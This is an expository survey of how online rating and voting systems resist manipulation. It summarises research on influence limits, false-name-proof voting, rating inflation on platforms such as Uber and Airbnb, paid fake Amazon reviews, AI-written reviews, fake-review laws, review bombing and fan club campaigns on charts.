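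Even where links are easy to form, responses to requests can help identify fake accounts, because people respond differently to fake and real users. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a method, developed on Facebook's network, that uses this difference and can detect new fake accounts after they have sent only a few friend requests.

### Letting accounts earn their influence

A system can use an account's past ratings to limit its influence, even without knowing who its friends are. But Yu and colleagues point out in *SybilGuard* (2008) that a fake account can behave well at first and attack later, doing far more harm than it ever did good. Resnick and Sami address this in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) by limiting the harm an account can do based on the good it has already done.

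The influence limiter works on sites that predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. When an account rates an item, the limiter records how far that rating moves the prediction for a particular user. If the user later rates the item, the limiter checks whether the account made the prediction better or worse. It then limits how far the account's next rating can move a prediction, so that the account's total harm can never exceed its total good by more than a small starting allowance.

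The designer sets each account's allowance at c/n, where n is the number of fakes to guard against and c is the total damage the designer will tolerate. An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most c of net damage, no matter how they time their ratings. This limit does not depend on how many of the other raters are honest.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 1,000, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.001. The site measures error as the square of the gap between its prediction and the outcome (1 for a like, 0 for a dislike). It predicts a 50% chance that a user will like a film, so the error will be 0.25 whether or not the user likes it. If a new account rates the film highly, the limiter lets it raise the prediction only to about 0.501, because a dislike would then increase the error by 0.001, the account's full allowance. If the user likes the film, the error falls by almost the same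 amount and the account's allowance nearly doubles.

If every prediction starts at 50% and the account is always right, it needs eleven correct ratings before it can move a prediction to 100%. With protection against a million fakes instead of a thousand, it would need about 21. Until then, the site ignores most of what a knowledgeable newcomer could contribute. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each genuine rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c, which is consistent with the wait only about doubling in this example.

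They also proved that any method with the same guarantee must have a loss of this order in the worst case. A fake account that guesses at random will sometimes be right several times in a row, so only a long record can distinguish it from a rater with good judgement. If an attacker can create unlimited fakes, a system that bounds the damage has to discard all the information genuine raters provide.

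Under the limiter, a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best to rate honestly, because only accurate predictions increase the allowance. But the limiter measures only the immediate change in a prediction. An attacker who knows how a site combines ratings may submit one that does little harm at first but distorts predictions after others have rated, a problem Resnick and Sami left open. The limiter also doesn't weight errors by their consequences, so an attacker could build up an allowance by rating films and use it to promote a fraudulent investment, if the same site recommended both. Finally, it needs users to rate items after seeing the predictions, because it uses those ratings to distinguish good advice from bad.

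### Voting rules that ignore extra votes

Economists and computer scientists also looked for "false-name-proof" counting rules, which give nobody a reason to open extra accounts. Majority voting between two options and taking the median both fail this test, because anyone can add votes for their favourite.

With two options and free accounts, very few voting rules meet the requirement. If A and B have one vote each, a rule that treats them alike must give each an even chance of winning. A second vote for A, or a hundredth, may come from the person who cast the first, so it must not improve A's chances. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, note that even the best such rule follows a unanimous vote and otherwise tosses a coin, including when the count is 100 to 1.

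Adding more options to the vote doesn't help. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, described every false-name-proof rule that treats the options alike and never makes a voter regret taking part. Each such rule sometimes picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that all the voters prefer. If even one account disagrees, it tosses a coin between the two, however large the majority.

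These results assume that extra votes cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer found that even a small cost makes a large difference. If c now stands for the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter, each extra vote can raise an option's chance of winning by up to c without making cheating worthwhile. When both options have some votes, the best rule gives the leader a chance of one half plus c times its lead, capped at 1. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance, a lead of two gives 80%, and a lead of four guarantees a win.

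As the number of voters grows, this rule almost always picks the option that the majority prefers, because close results become rarer. The number of voters needed depends on the stakes. If an extra account costs ten cents and winning is worth $1,000 to someone, c is 0.0001. A lead of 100 votes then gives an option only a 51% chance of winning, and it needs a lead of 5,000 to be certain of winning.

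People who want the same result can also share the cost. Suppose each extra vote has a cost c of 0.15, and two supporters of A face two supporters of B. If each of A's supporters casts one extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. To remove this incentive, the rule must respond less and less to each additional vote as the group grows. Wagman and Conitzer show that even with a very large number of voters, the best rule of this kind performs poorly. If c is 0.1 and two-thirds of voters prefer A, B still wins at least 40% of the time.

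## Why nearly everyone gets five stars on work, ride and home-rental platforms, 2008–2026

Limits on fake accounts don't stop real customers from giving five stars for mediocre work. On platforms where people hire freelancers, book drivers or rent each other's homes, most ratings are perfect. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) cites a finding that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars. Many of those rides were no doubt fine, but average ratings on such platforms have also risen over the years. Economists call this rise "rating inflation" when raters' satisfaction has not risen to match.

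Uber can remove drivers whose average rating falls below a local minimum. If that minimum is 4.6, a driver who gets four stars on every trip can be removed, while a driver who gets nine fives for each one-star rating averages exactly 4.6 and stays. A passenger who gives four stars to mean "a good, ordinary ride" therefore pushes the driver toward removal. Passengers don't need to know the exact cutoff to be influenced by it. Filippas and colleagues describe it as widely known that anything below five stars on Uber or Lyft counts as bad, and a passenger who knows this and wishes the driver no harm will give five.

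### How a four becomes a bad rating

Filippas and colleagues attribute rating inflation to the harm that bad ratings do. A bad rating reduces the rated person's future work, and some of that harm comes back to the rater as guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. As more raters round up, the average rises, and a score that was once respectable starts to look poor. Giving that score then does more harm, so fewer people give it, and the average rises again. On the freelance market they studied most closely, the average rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007, when four stars was above average, to 4.85 by May 2016.

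The paper's formal model has only two ratings, good and bad. In its example, half of workers are strong and do good work 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and do so 20% of the time. Suppose good work is worth $100 to an employer and bad work is worth nothing. Employers see a worker's latest rating and pay what they expect the work to be worth.

If every employer rates honestly, 80 of every 100 strong workers and 20 of every 100 weak ones get a good rating. A worker with a good rating is therefore 80% likely to be strong and earns $68 on the next job. A worker with a bad rating earns $32, which is $36 less.

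An employer who receives bad work gets some satisfaction from rating it honestly, but also feels some share of the worker's loss from a bad rating. Suppose the satisfaction is worth $9 and the share varies evenly across employers, from none of the loss to all of it. If a bad rating initially costs the worker $36, employers who feel more than a quarter of that loss will give a good rating instead. As more employers do this, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of skill and earns the worker less. The loss from a bad rating therefore shrinks, and fewer employers want to switch. The market settles when 40% of disappointed employers are honest. At that point 80% of ratings are good, although half of all work is still bad.

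| Disappointed employers who rate honestly | Share of ratings that are good | Pay after a good rating | Pay after a bad rating | Cost of a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | $68.00 | $32 | $36.00 |
| 40% | 80% | $54.50 | $32 | $22.50 |
| Almost none | nearly 100% | $50.00 | $32 | $18.00 |

The model predicts that ratings will rise quickly and then level off, as they did on the freelance market. As ratings rise, the penalty for a bad one shrinks in the model but grows in the verbal account. It shrinks because nobody in the model gives a false bad rating, so a bad rating means the same thing however many employers lie.

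An appendix to the paper changes this by adding a third outcome, work so poor that only weak workers produce it and employers always report it. Suppose a tenth of weak workers' jobs are such disasters, each costing the employer $100. If all employers rate honestly, a bad rating costs the worker $42. If half of them hide merely disappointing work, the cost falls to $31. If all of them hide it, only disasters get bad ratings, so a bad rating proves that the worker is weak, and the cost rises to $37. The spiral in the verbal account therefore depends on some raters continuing to report the worst work, and even then it may begin only after inflation is well advanced.

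### Lower standards or better work

Ratings can also rise because the work improves. Filippas and colleagues obtained several years of ratings from five marketplaces: two for freelance work and one each for home rentals, rentals of a durable good, and local services. Average ratings rose in all five, even though each had rules to prevent retaliatory ratings. Only one of the freelance marketplaces supplied enough detail to distinguish lower standards among raters from better work.

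On that market, the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Average scores rose similarly for first-time and experienced employers, and for jobs under $100 and over $1,000, so a changing mix of users or jobs is unlikely to explain the trend.

Filippas and colleagues estimated how much standards had fallen by comparing employers' star ratings with their written comments. They trained a program on 1,492 early reviews to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars in early 2006 to 4.86 in early 2016, but the program predicted only 4.25 from the later comments. The 0.61-star difference, about 68% of the rise, came from employers giving more stars for the same kind of comment. Training the program on a larger set of later reviews reduced the estimate to 57%.

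Filippas, Horton and Golden also looked for identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015. Employers who wrote "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Based on 7,300 matched pairs, the 2019 draft of *Reputation Inflation* attributes about 52% of the rise in ratings between those years to lower standards. Their first working paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), had given the share as "at least 35-45%", and the published *Reputation Inflation* (2022) attributes "much of" the rise to inflation.

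These estimates could be too low, because praise inflates too. One employer described a freelancer's work as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". They could also be too high, because words are an imperfect guide to satisfaction, and a program that relies on them will probably count some real improvement as inflation. Falling standards seem to explain a large part of the rise, but the estimated share depends heavily on the method.

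### When private ratings became public

A second comparison uses employers' private answers rather than comments. From April 2013 the freelance market also asked employers whether they would hire the worker again, and neither the worker nor other employers would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4% of public ratings in the same period were three stars or lower. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% gave the worker four stars or more in public, and 16% gave a perfect or nearly perfect score. Employers almost never praised a worker in private and criticized the same worker in public.

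In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly. Employers were apparently becoming less satisfied but more generous in their public ratings.

In March 2015, the platform began to show each worker's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that workers could not tell which employer had given which score. If employers had been hiding their views only because they feared angering workers, this protection should have kept the scores candid.

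Private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of written comments changed little. After the change, scores averaged 0.13 points higher than the comments predicted. In Filippas and colleagues' preferred estimate, scores jumped by about 0.07 points and then rose another 0.011 a month. Their 2019 draft calculated that the average would reach the maximum of 10 in about seven years if scores kept rising at that rate, though they expected the growth to slow.

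The change was small, about 8% of the usual spread in the gap between scores and comments. The platform also published everyone's scores at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Still, the timing is hard to explain unless employers cared about the consequences of their ratings. Filippas and colleagues favour guilt as the motive, because workers could not trace a low score to the employer who gave it. They acknowledge that workers may instead have started telling employers how much the private score mattered. In a survey of the platform's employers, 20% said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

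If guilt drives rating inflation, ratings of films or products should inflate less than ratings of people, because a low rating doesn't obviously hurt any individual. Yet Janssen and Ribar found that scores rose strongly across more than 5 million reviews on a wine platform. Raters may also learn generosity from one another. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of how reviewers settle into a platform's community, finds that reviewers inflate their ratings less as newcomers than in a later "inflator" phase, which comes before they become veterans.

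### Airbnb hides the first review

Until 2014, Airbnb published guests' and hosts' reviews of each other immediately, as eBay had done with its ratings. It then tested whether hiding reviews until both sides had written one would reduce retaliation. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports the experiment, which Grewal designed while working at Airbnb. The sample covers stays that ended between 10 May and 12 June 2014, including about 60,000 in the control group, where reviews were still published immediately.

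Hiding reviews encouraged people to write them. In the control group, guests reviewed 67% of stays and hosts reviewed 72%. *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the change raised hosts' rate by 7 percentage points and also raised guests' rate. Once the other side had reviewed, guests became 39% more likely, and hosts 74% more likely, to review within a day. Fradkin and colleagues suggest that people wanted to see what the other had written, or wanted their own reviews to be visible. By contrast, in the Cologne laboratory experiment that preceded eBay's redesign, blind ratings reduced the number of people who left feedback.

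Ratings changed very little. The share of guests giving five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share writing something negative rose from 13% to 14%. Fradkin and colleagues found that guests and hosts retaliated less and traded less praise, since second reviews no longer followed first reviews as they had. But the more candid reviews did not measurably help guests avoid bad hosts. Airbnb extended the new rule to the whole site in July 2014, and the five-star share again fell slightly.

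The small effect could mean that guests had few complaints to hide. When Airbnb asked guests anonymously whether they would recommend the place they had stayed in, 97% said yes. Of those who said no, only 6% had given five stars in public. Fradkin and colleagues estimated in 2015 that three sources of bias, including fear of retaliation, together lowered the share of stays that received a negative review by less than one percentage point. They concluded that even without those biases, the share of five-star ratings on Airbnb would remain well above the 44% on the hotel site Expedia.

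The overall figure is small partly because bad stays are rare. Guests who had a negative experience didn't mention it in a review 56% of the time, mostly because they wrote no review. Future guests trying to avoid the worst hosts therefore lack more than half of the relevant warnings, even though the average rating is nearly right.

Hiding reviews for a time also doesn't stop guests from inflating ratings out of kindness, because the host will eventually read what they wrote. Fradkin and colleagues compared stays with hosts who sometimes rented out a room and sometimes the whole home. Guests who rented a room, and so were more likely to meet the host, more often gave four or five stars to a place they would not recommend. One guest who had not left a review explained that the host had been welcoming and "we didn't want to have any bad feelings".

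Friendly contact may also make the stay better. In *You Get What You Give*, Proserpio, Xu and Zervas (2018) argue that hosts and guests make more effort when the other is considerate, so some high ratings reflect a better visit. They found that hosts who wrote longer reviews of their guests received higher ratings, and they took review length as a sign that a host cares how guests behave. Occasional hosts also had higher ratings than frequent ones, however much contact they had with guests. Review length is only a rough measure of a host's attitude, and a conscientious host might both write longer reviews and keep a cleaner flat. But the explanation fits the private recommendations, most of which were also favourable.

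### Paying the silent guests

Airbnb ran another experiment to find out what guests who left no review had thought. It offered them a $25 coupon for writing one. Review rates rose by 6.4 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 2.1 points. Judging by the guests' earlier reviews, the coupon had not made them harsher, so the lower ratings came mainly from people who would not otherwise have left a review.

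This is self-selection rather than misreporting, and it lowered the five-star share slightly more than hiding reviews did. It also supports Dellarocas and Wood's inference from eBay that people who leave no feedback are often disappointed, although Fradkin and colleagues found the pattern weaker on Airbnb.

The extra reviews did little for the market. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2023) found that they were more negative on average and changed which kinds of bookings took place, but that the properties receiving them sold the same number of nights. Measures of the quality of stays fell in one version of the paper (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) and did not improve in another. In either case, the coupons produced more honest information but did not visibly help guests find better places.

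### What an inflated score still reveals

Scores can be far too high on average and still distinguish good workers from bad ones. In the worked example, once the market has settled, strong workers get good ratings 92% of the time and weak ones 68%. Over 25 jobs, a strong worker would typically collect 23 good ratings and a weak one 17, so an employer who knows how generous raters are could usually tell the two apart. Horton has argued, in a statement published with INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), that reputation systems, as currently designed, "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance", which would be true if everyone's score became identical.

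Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, reached a similar conclusion using a model fitted to eBay data and a survey. They estimate that after 25 transactions a buyer has a better than 95% chance of correctly predicting a seller's type, even though the ratings are biased. The estimate assumes that buyers interpret ratings well. It is also less reassuring for freelance markets, where a worker may complete only a few jobs a year and the platform shows an average that hides small differences among workers near the top.

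Inflation can also be profitable. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* (Aziz et al., 2022) examines a platform that changed how it displayed ratings in one neighbourhood, which raised the averages there and narrowed the differences between them. Compared with other areas, customers bought more and sellers' sales grew. Customers also tried fewer sellers, and sales became more concentrated among the popular ones, according to *Inflation of online ratings can be beneficial and detrimental* (2022), a Carnegie Mellon University summary. A platform that earns a commission on each sale may therefore have little reason to bring ratings down, at least in the short run, while much of the harm falls on new sellers.

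### Changing what the stars mean

A platform can try rewording its rating scale so that each level has an honest meaning again. *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, by Garg and Johari, describes a randomised trial on a large online labour market that added a question to employers' feedback forms and varied its wording. Some versions replaced numbers with phrases, most of them favourable, so that an employer could choose a moderately positive answer and keep the highest for exceptional work. Ratings on these scales were much less bunched at the top and more informative about freelancers' quality.

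The verbal scale makes it easier to be candid, because calling somebody "good" feels kinder than giving three stars out of five. It also makes exaggeration harder to excuse, since an employer used to giving five stars for average work would obviously be lying if he called the same person the best he had ever hired.

Labels alone may not be enough to prevent inflated ratings. In 2015 Airbnb's mobile app labelled three stars "average" and four "great", but guests gave about 4.7 stars on average. Most guests reviewed from a desktop browser, so many may never have seen the labels. Raters have not yet developed a habit of generosity on a new scale, but they could. The freelance market's private scores were candid at first, but began to inflate when they affected workers' prospects. Filippas and colleagues expect that a higher top level or extra categories would help only temporarily.

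Their model suggests two more lasting changes. One is to make honesty more rewarding. In the example, doubling the satisfaction of telling the truth from $9 to $18 raises the share of employers who rate bad work honestly from 40% to 67%. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, gives badges to its best reviewers and shows how each reviewer's ratings are distributed, so anyone can see when a reviewer gives only fives.

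The other is to reduce the share of the harm that raters feel. In the example, halving that share for every employer has the same effect as doubling the reward. But the freelance market had already made individual private scores hard to trace, and the scores still rose. Raters would also feel less pressure to inflate their ratings if bad ones harmed workers less, but then the ratings would do less to guide hiring. Filippas and colleagues see an inherent tension between giving ratings consequences and keeping them informative.

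A platform can instead limit how many top ratings each person gives. The US Army, for example, allows senior officers to give a "most qualified" rating to no more than half of the people they evaluate. A limit like this works when one person compares many people at once, but a passenger rates one driver at a time and may take only three rides in a year, all of them good.

Sterner's survey of the evidence, *Biases in online reputation systems* (2026), found that remedies for one distortion often worsen another. Strict checks on who may review keep out fake reviews, but they also reduce the number of genuine ones and may make reviewers less typical of customers.

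Platforms can also learn from how many guests leave no review, which doesn't require anyone to rate more harshly. Suppose two hosts each have 20 positive reviews and no negative ones, but one has had 25 guests and the other 60. Their public records look equally good, yet 80% of the first host's guests left a positive review and only 33% of the second's did. eBay's search results produced better matches when they used this ratio of positive reviews to sales, according to earlier work that Fradkin and colleagues cite. The coupon experiment supports using the ratio, since it found that guests who don't leave reviews are less satisfied on average. The measure works best while sellers don't know about it, because a host who knew could raise the ratio by pestering every contented guest for a review.

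## Product and film reviews: self-selection, paid praise and review bombing, 2006–2026

People who review books, films and household goods have no reason to fear retaliation, because nobody rates them in return, but their ratings still cluster at the top. Between February and July 2005, 78% of book ratings and 72% of video ratings on Amazon were four or five stars. Most of the others were one star, with very few in between, so a chart of the ratings looks like a letter J.

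Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009), in *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, attribute the J-shaped distribution to two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so those who would dislike a product rarely rate it. Buyers who are delighted or angry are also more likely to write a review than those with moderate opinions. To test this, Hu and colleagues had every participant in an experiment review the same music CD. Only 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one star, while most ratings fell in the middle. On Amazon, the same CD had a J-shaped distribution and a higher average. The experiment suggests that a J-shaped distribution can arise without anybody lying, but it can't separate the two effects because participants neither chose the CD nor decided whether to review it.

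Reviewers also see what others wrote before them. Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral tested how much this matters in a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. MIT News reported that the experiment covered 101,281 reader comments over five months, and that the researchers artificially changed some comments' scores. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, an artificial boost made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct artificially lowered scores.

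This herding makes early votes more valuable to a manipulator. In the café example, a dishonest rating lost its influence as honest ones accumulated. But if later raters partly copy the score they see, an early fake rating can keep some of its influence through them.

### Hotels with something to gain

A fake review is hard to recognise because its writer tries to sound like a customer. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) studied fakes without having to identify any, by comparing reviews of 2,931 hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through the site in the previous six months, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor.

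For each hotel, they subtracted the share of five-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. The two sites may attract different travellers, so a gap alone is weak evidence of cheating. They therefore checked whether the gap was larger for hotels with more to gain from cheating. A company with many hotels risks the reputation of all of them if one employee is caught, while the owner of a single hotel has less to lose.

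The gap was 2.4 percentage points larger for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points smaller for hotels whose owners had several hotels. Together, these differences amount to about seven extra five-star reviews for an independent hotel with a small owner, out of the 120 reviews that an average hotel had on TripAdvisor. Using the same calculation, Mayzlin and colleagues found that a hotel within half a kilometre of an independent competitor with a small owner had about six more one- and two-star reviews than an isolated hotel.

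The extra praise could be sincere if TripAdvisor's users like independent hotels more than Expedia's do. The extra complaints are harder to explain by a difference in taste, since travellers have little reason to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. Neither figure shows how common fake reviews were overall, because the method measures only differences between types of hotel.

### Paying for a verified purchase

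Requiring a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive, but a seller can cover the cost. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The version in Xiuyi He's *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023) counted about 23 such groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members each. A recruit buys the product at full price, posts a five-star review and then receives a refund through PayPal. Amazon labels the review a "verified purchase", though in many cases the reviewer has never opened the box.

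Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. A fake review costs the seller $19.40, made up of the $15 product, $2 in Amazon commission, and about $2.40 in sales tax and PayPal fees. Each additional genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost after two or three sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.40 and each sale earns only $3, so the seller needs eight or nine. Fake praise is therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price. Fake negative reviews of a competitor's product are less attractive, because the attacker has to pay the competitor's full price and shares the benefit with every other seller of similar goods.

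In 2006, Mayzlin and Dellarocas published theoretical papers that reached different conclusions about who would buy fake praise. Mayzlin predicted that makers of worse products would spend more on it. Dellarocas found that better sellers might spend more if each improvement in a rating brought in more extra customers than the last. In that case, fake reviews would work rather like advertising and could help shoppers find good products.

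He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Many already had plenty of reviews, and their average ratings were slightly higher than those of comparable products. After recruitment began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Within two to four weeks the ratings had fallen back to about their old level.

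When sellers stopped recruiting, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. It rose most for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, the ones that might have had an innocent need for a few first reviews. Some angry buyers may have been punishing an inflated score rather than describing a terrible product, but He and colleagues reasonably count that as evidence of harm too. On the whole, the results favour Mayzlin's prediction.

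Fake reviews also seem to have increased sales, though this is harder to establish because many sellers cut prices or bought advertising at the same time. Sherry He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020 to address this problem. Sellers who had started recruiting fake reviewers around then got almost no increase in reviews. Compared with their products, those of other recruiting sellers improved their Amazon sales rank by about 31%. The comparison group contained only 48 products after matching, and their sellers had all started recruiting as the pandemic was spreading. The analysis adjusted for weekly changes that affected every product equally, but not for changes specific to these products.

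Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products that had recruited reviewers, compared with 23% on similar products. Deletion took more than 100 days on average, while most recruitment campaigns lasted less than a month. A later study, described in Nautilus, suggests that sellers who recruit reviewers could be found faster by looking for products that share unusually many reviewers, because these sellers hire from a fairly small pool of people.

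### Reviews written by AI

Sellers once needed a person to write each fake review, but they can now generate the text with a language model. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) mainly finds that neither humans nor machines can tell fake product reviews from real ones. If that is right, estimates of the share of AI-written reviews deserve little trust when they rely on detection software.

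Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, study 13.8 million reviews from Trustpilot, a site that rates businesses, without using detection software. Trustpilot marks reviews as verified if it can link them to a real transaction. Lerman and colleagues checked whether unverified reviews changed more than verified ones during the weeks in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. This comparison is similar to the one between Expedia and TripAdvisor.

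In the seven days after these events, unverified reviews became more negative, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ones. The change was small and followed new models rather than price cuts. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack competitors. This is plausible because posting an unverified attack on Trustpilot doesn't require buying anything. But Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and its filters may be better at catching businesses that praise themselves than those that attack competitors. Unhappy customers may instead have used the new models to write honest complaints.

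The study measures only the change around each event in reviews that survived Trustpilot's filters, not the share of reviews that AI wrote. Its data end in December 2024, before the release of much more capable models.

### Laws against fake reviews

Regulators at first relied on general rules against misleading consumers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case in February 2019 against a company accused of buying Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020.

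The United States and Britain now have specific bans on fake reviews. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 forbids businesses to create, buy or sell fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and lets the agency seek civil penalties from those who do so knowingly. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes, and the CMA can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In 2025 Google and Amazon each gave the CMA formal undertakings to improve their handling of fake reviews.

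The American rule mainly targets the businesses behind fake reviews and largely exempts sites that only host reviews. The British duty on sites seems better suited to the problem He and colleagues found on Amazon, where sellers profited from fake reviews for weeks before the site removed them.

### Review bombing

These laws hardly apply to unpaid people who post their own ratings, even if thousands do so together. A review bomb is a sudden flood of bad reviews from people who want to lower a score or provoke a response.

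The largest documented case began in June 2020, when Sony released the video game *The Last of Us Part II*. Some players objected to its female leads and its gay and lesbian characters, and according to press reports they organised a campaign before the release. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, collected about 65,000 reviews of the game from Metacritic, where any registered user can score a game from 0 to 10. The average score fell below 5 in the first days and settled at 5.7, compared with a typical score of about 7.

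About 70% of the scores in English were 0, 1 or 10, and 79% of the accounts had never reviewed anything else. Although this pattern can suggest fake accounts, most of the reviewers were probably real people. Cantone and colleagues found signs of fakery, such as near-identical usernames or copied text, in fewer than 4% of reviews, and accounts that had reviewed other products were, if anything, slightly harsher than the rest. These checks would have missed skilful fakes, and Metacritic may already have deleted some fake reviews.

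The bad reviews came mostly in the first four to six days, and a wave of very good ones followed. Some of the people who gave the game a 10 wrote that it did not deserve one and that they were trying to offset the unfair scores, much as the café's tenth customer reported a 5 to pull the average up towards 4. It is less clear that the people who gave it a 0 were misreporting. Someone who finds a game morally objectionable may sincerely think it deserves a 0, even if another player reading the reviews wants to know about the graphics.

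A few weeks later, Metacritic began blocking user reviews of games for the first 36 hours after release. It told GameSpot that this would give people time to play before reviewing (*Metacritic Will Delay User Reviews For Games*). The company denied that the campaign had prompted the change, GamesIndustry.biz reported in *Metacritic now delays user reviews* (2020). Such a short delay probably would not have prevented the campaign, since most of the early reviewers could have posted a day or two later.

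The film site Rotten Tomatoes had a similar problem in 2019 with *Captain Marvel*, a superhero film with a female lead. Shortly before the release, the site stopped accepting audience reviews of unreleased films, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *When 'Captain Marvel' became a target, the rules changed*. This postponed the bad ratings, but by the afternoon after the first Thursday-night showings, the film had more than 10,000 user ratings and a score of 34%, as Raftery (2019) reported in *Trolls Are Tanking Captain Marvel's Rotten Tomatoes Reviews*.

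Rotten Tomatoes cut the number of *Captain Marvel* reviews to about 7,000 that day, but the total soon passed 54,000, with a score of 58%. CinemaBlend's *Why Thousands Of Captain Marvel Reviews Were Purged From Rotten Tomatoes* contrasts this score with the film's A grade from CinemaScore, which surveys cinema audiences on opening night. The film still broke box-office records. According to *Rotten Tomatoes is changing audience review capabilities to tackle review bombing*, the site later began to base its main audience score on people it could confirm had bought a ticket.

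A ticket check keeps out reviewers who have not paid, but paying customers can still coordinate their reviews. Steam, Valve's PC game shop, counts only reviews from people who bought the game there and have played it, according to Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guide for developers. Since 2019 it has also excluded whole periods from a game's score. Software detects unusual surges in reviews, and staff then decide whether the complaints are "off-topic", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*. If they are, all reviews from that period, including honest ones, stay visible but stop counting towards the score. Valve said its staff could not feasibly read every review, as PC Gamer reported in *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*.

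Deciding what counts as off-topic is hard. Valve accepts complaints about a developer's business practices as valid feedback, but it excludes surges of reviews unrelated to the product. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) describes a program that could tell review bombing from ordinary bad ratings with 88% accuracy, but it was trained on examples labelled by people, and the paper calls such labelling highly subjective. Ribeiro's program for detecting review bombing incidents on Steam scored 0.67 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed incidents and false alarms.

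Excluding reviews from a review-bombing period corrects a game's displayed score, but there is less evidence about whether this affects sales. Valve says that review bombs die down within a few days and that it has seen no correlation between them and purchases. A long enough campaign could still hurt a game, since Steam is less likely to feature games whose share of positive reviews falls below 40%.

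## Fan campaigns on music charts, trending lists and televised votes, 2015–2026

Unlike review bombers, fan clubs organise to raise a score, and some do it every day for years. They mostly target counts of behaviour rather than opinion. Music charts count plays and sales, lists of trending topics count posts, and televised contests count votes. Leaving a song playing overnight on a muted phone is misreporting, because the chart counts plays that nobody heard. A fan who plays a song forty times because she loves it isn't misreporting, though she may add the same number of plays.

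### How a fan club runs a campaign

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues spent two years with 43 "core fans", the organisers of 12 Chinese fan clubs, for *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2025). Two of the researchers also took part as ordinary fans, spending an hour or two each weekday liking, reposting and commenting as instructed. The organisers believe that brands and television producers check the numbers of likes, reposts and comments before hiring anyone, so they expect higher numbers to bring their idol more work.

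Fan club organisers first try to learn which signals a platform counts, which they call "decoding". They borrow instructions from other clubs, try them out, and watch whether posts about their idol rise. A fan who worked at Sina, the company behind the social network Weibo, told one organiser that a topic is more likely to trend if fans interact with the post at the top of it than if they spread their likes over many posts. She rewrote her instructions, and when the topic trended for about two hours, she concluded that the tip was right. But the topic might have trended anyway, and fans may be wrong about much of what they think they have decoded.

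Organisers then write instructions that anyone can follow, usually as images, since these are easy to share. One organiser wrote two sets for the video site Bilibili, because its phone app needed a tap every 20 minutes while its website could loop a video unattended. She therefore asked fans to play videos in the morning, when they were at their work computers.

The tasks depend on the platform and the fans. On Weibo, organisers believe that long reply chains make a comment more visible only if the repliers are paying members who have interacted with that account on at least five of the past 30 days. They think Weibo treats other repliers as bots and pushes their comments to the bottom. Chinese clubs for Korean pop (K-pop) stars are small enough to reserve this task for qualifying members, while clubs for Chinese celebrities, which have far more followers to control, tell everyone to avoid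 it.

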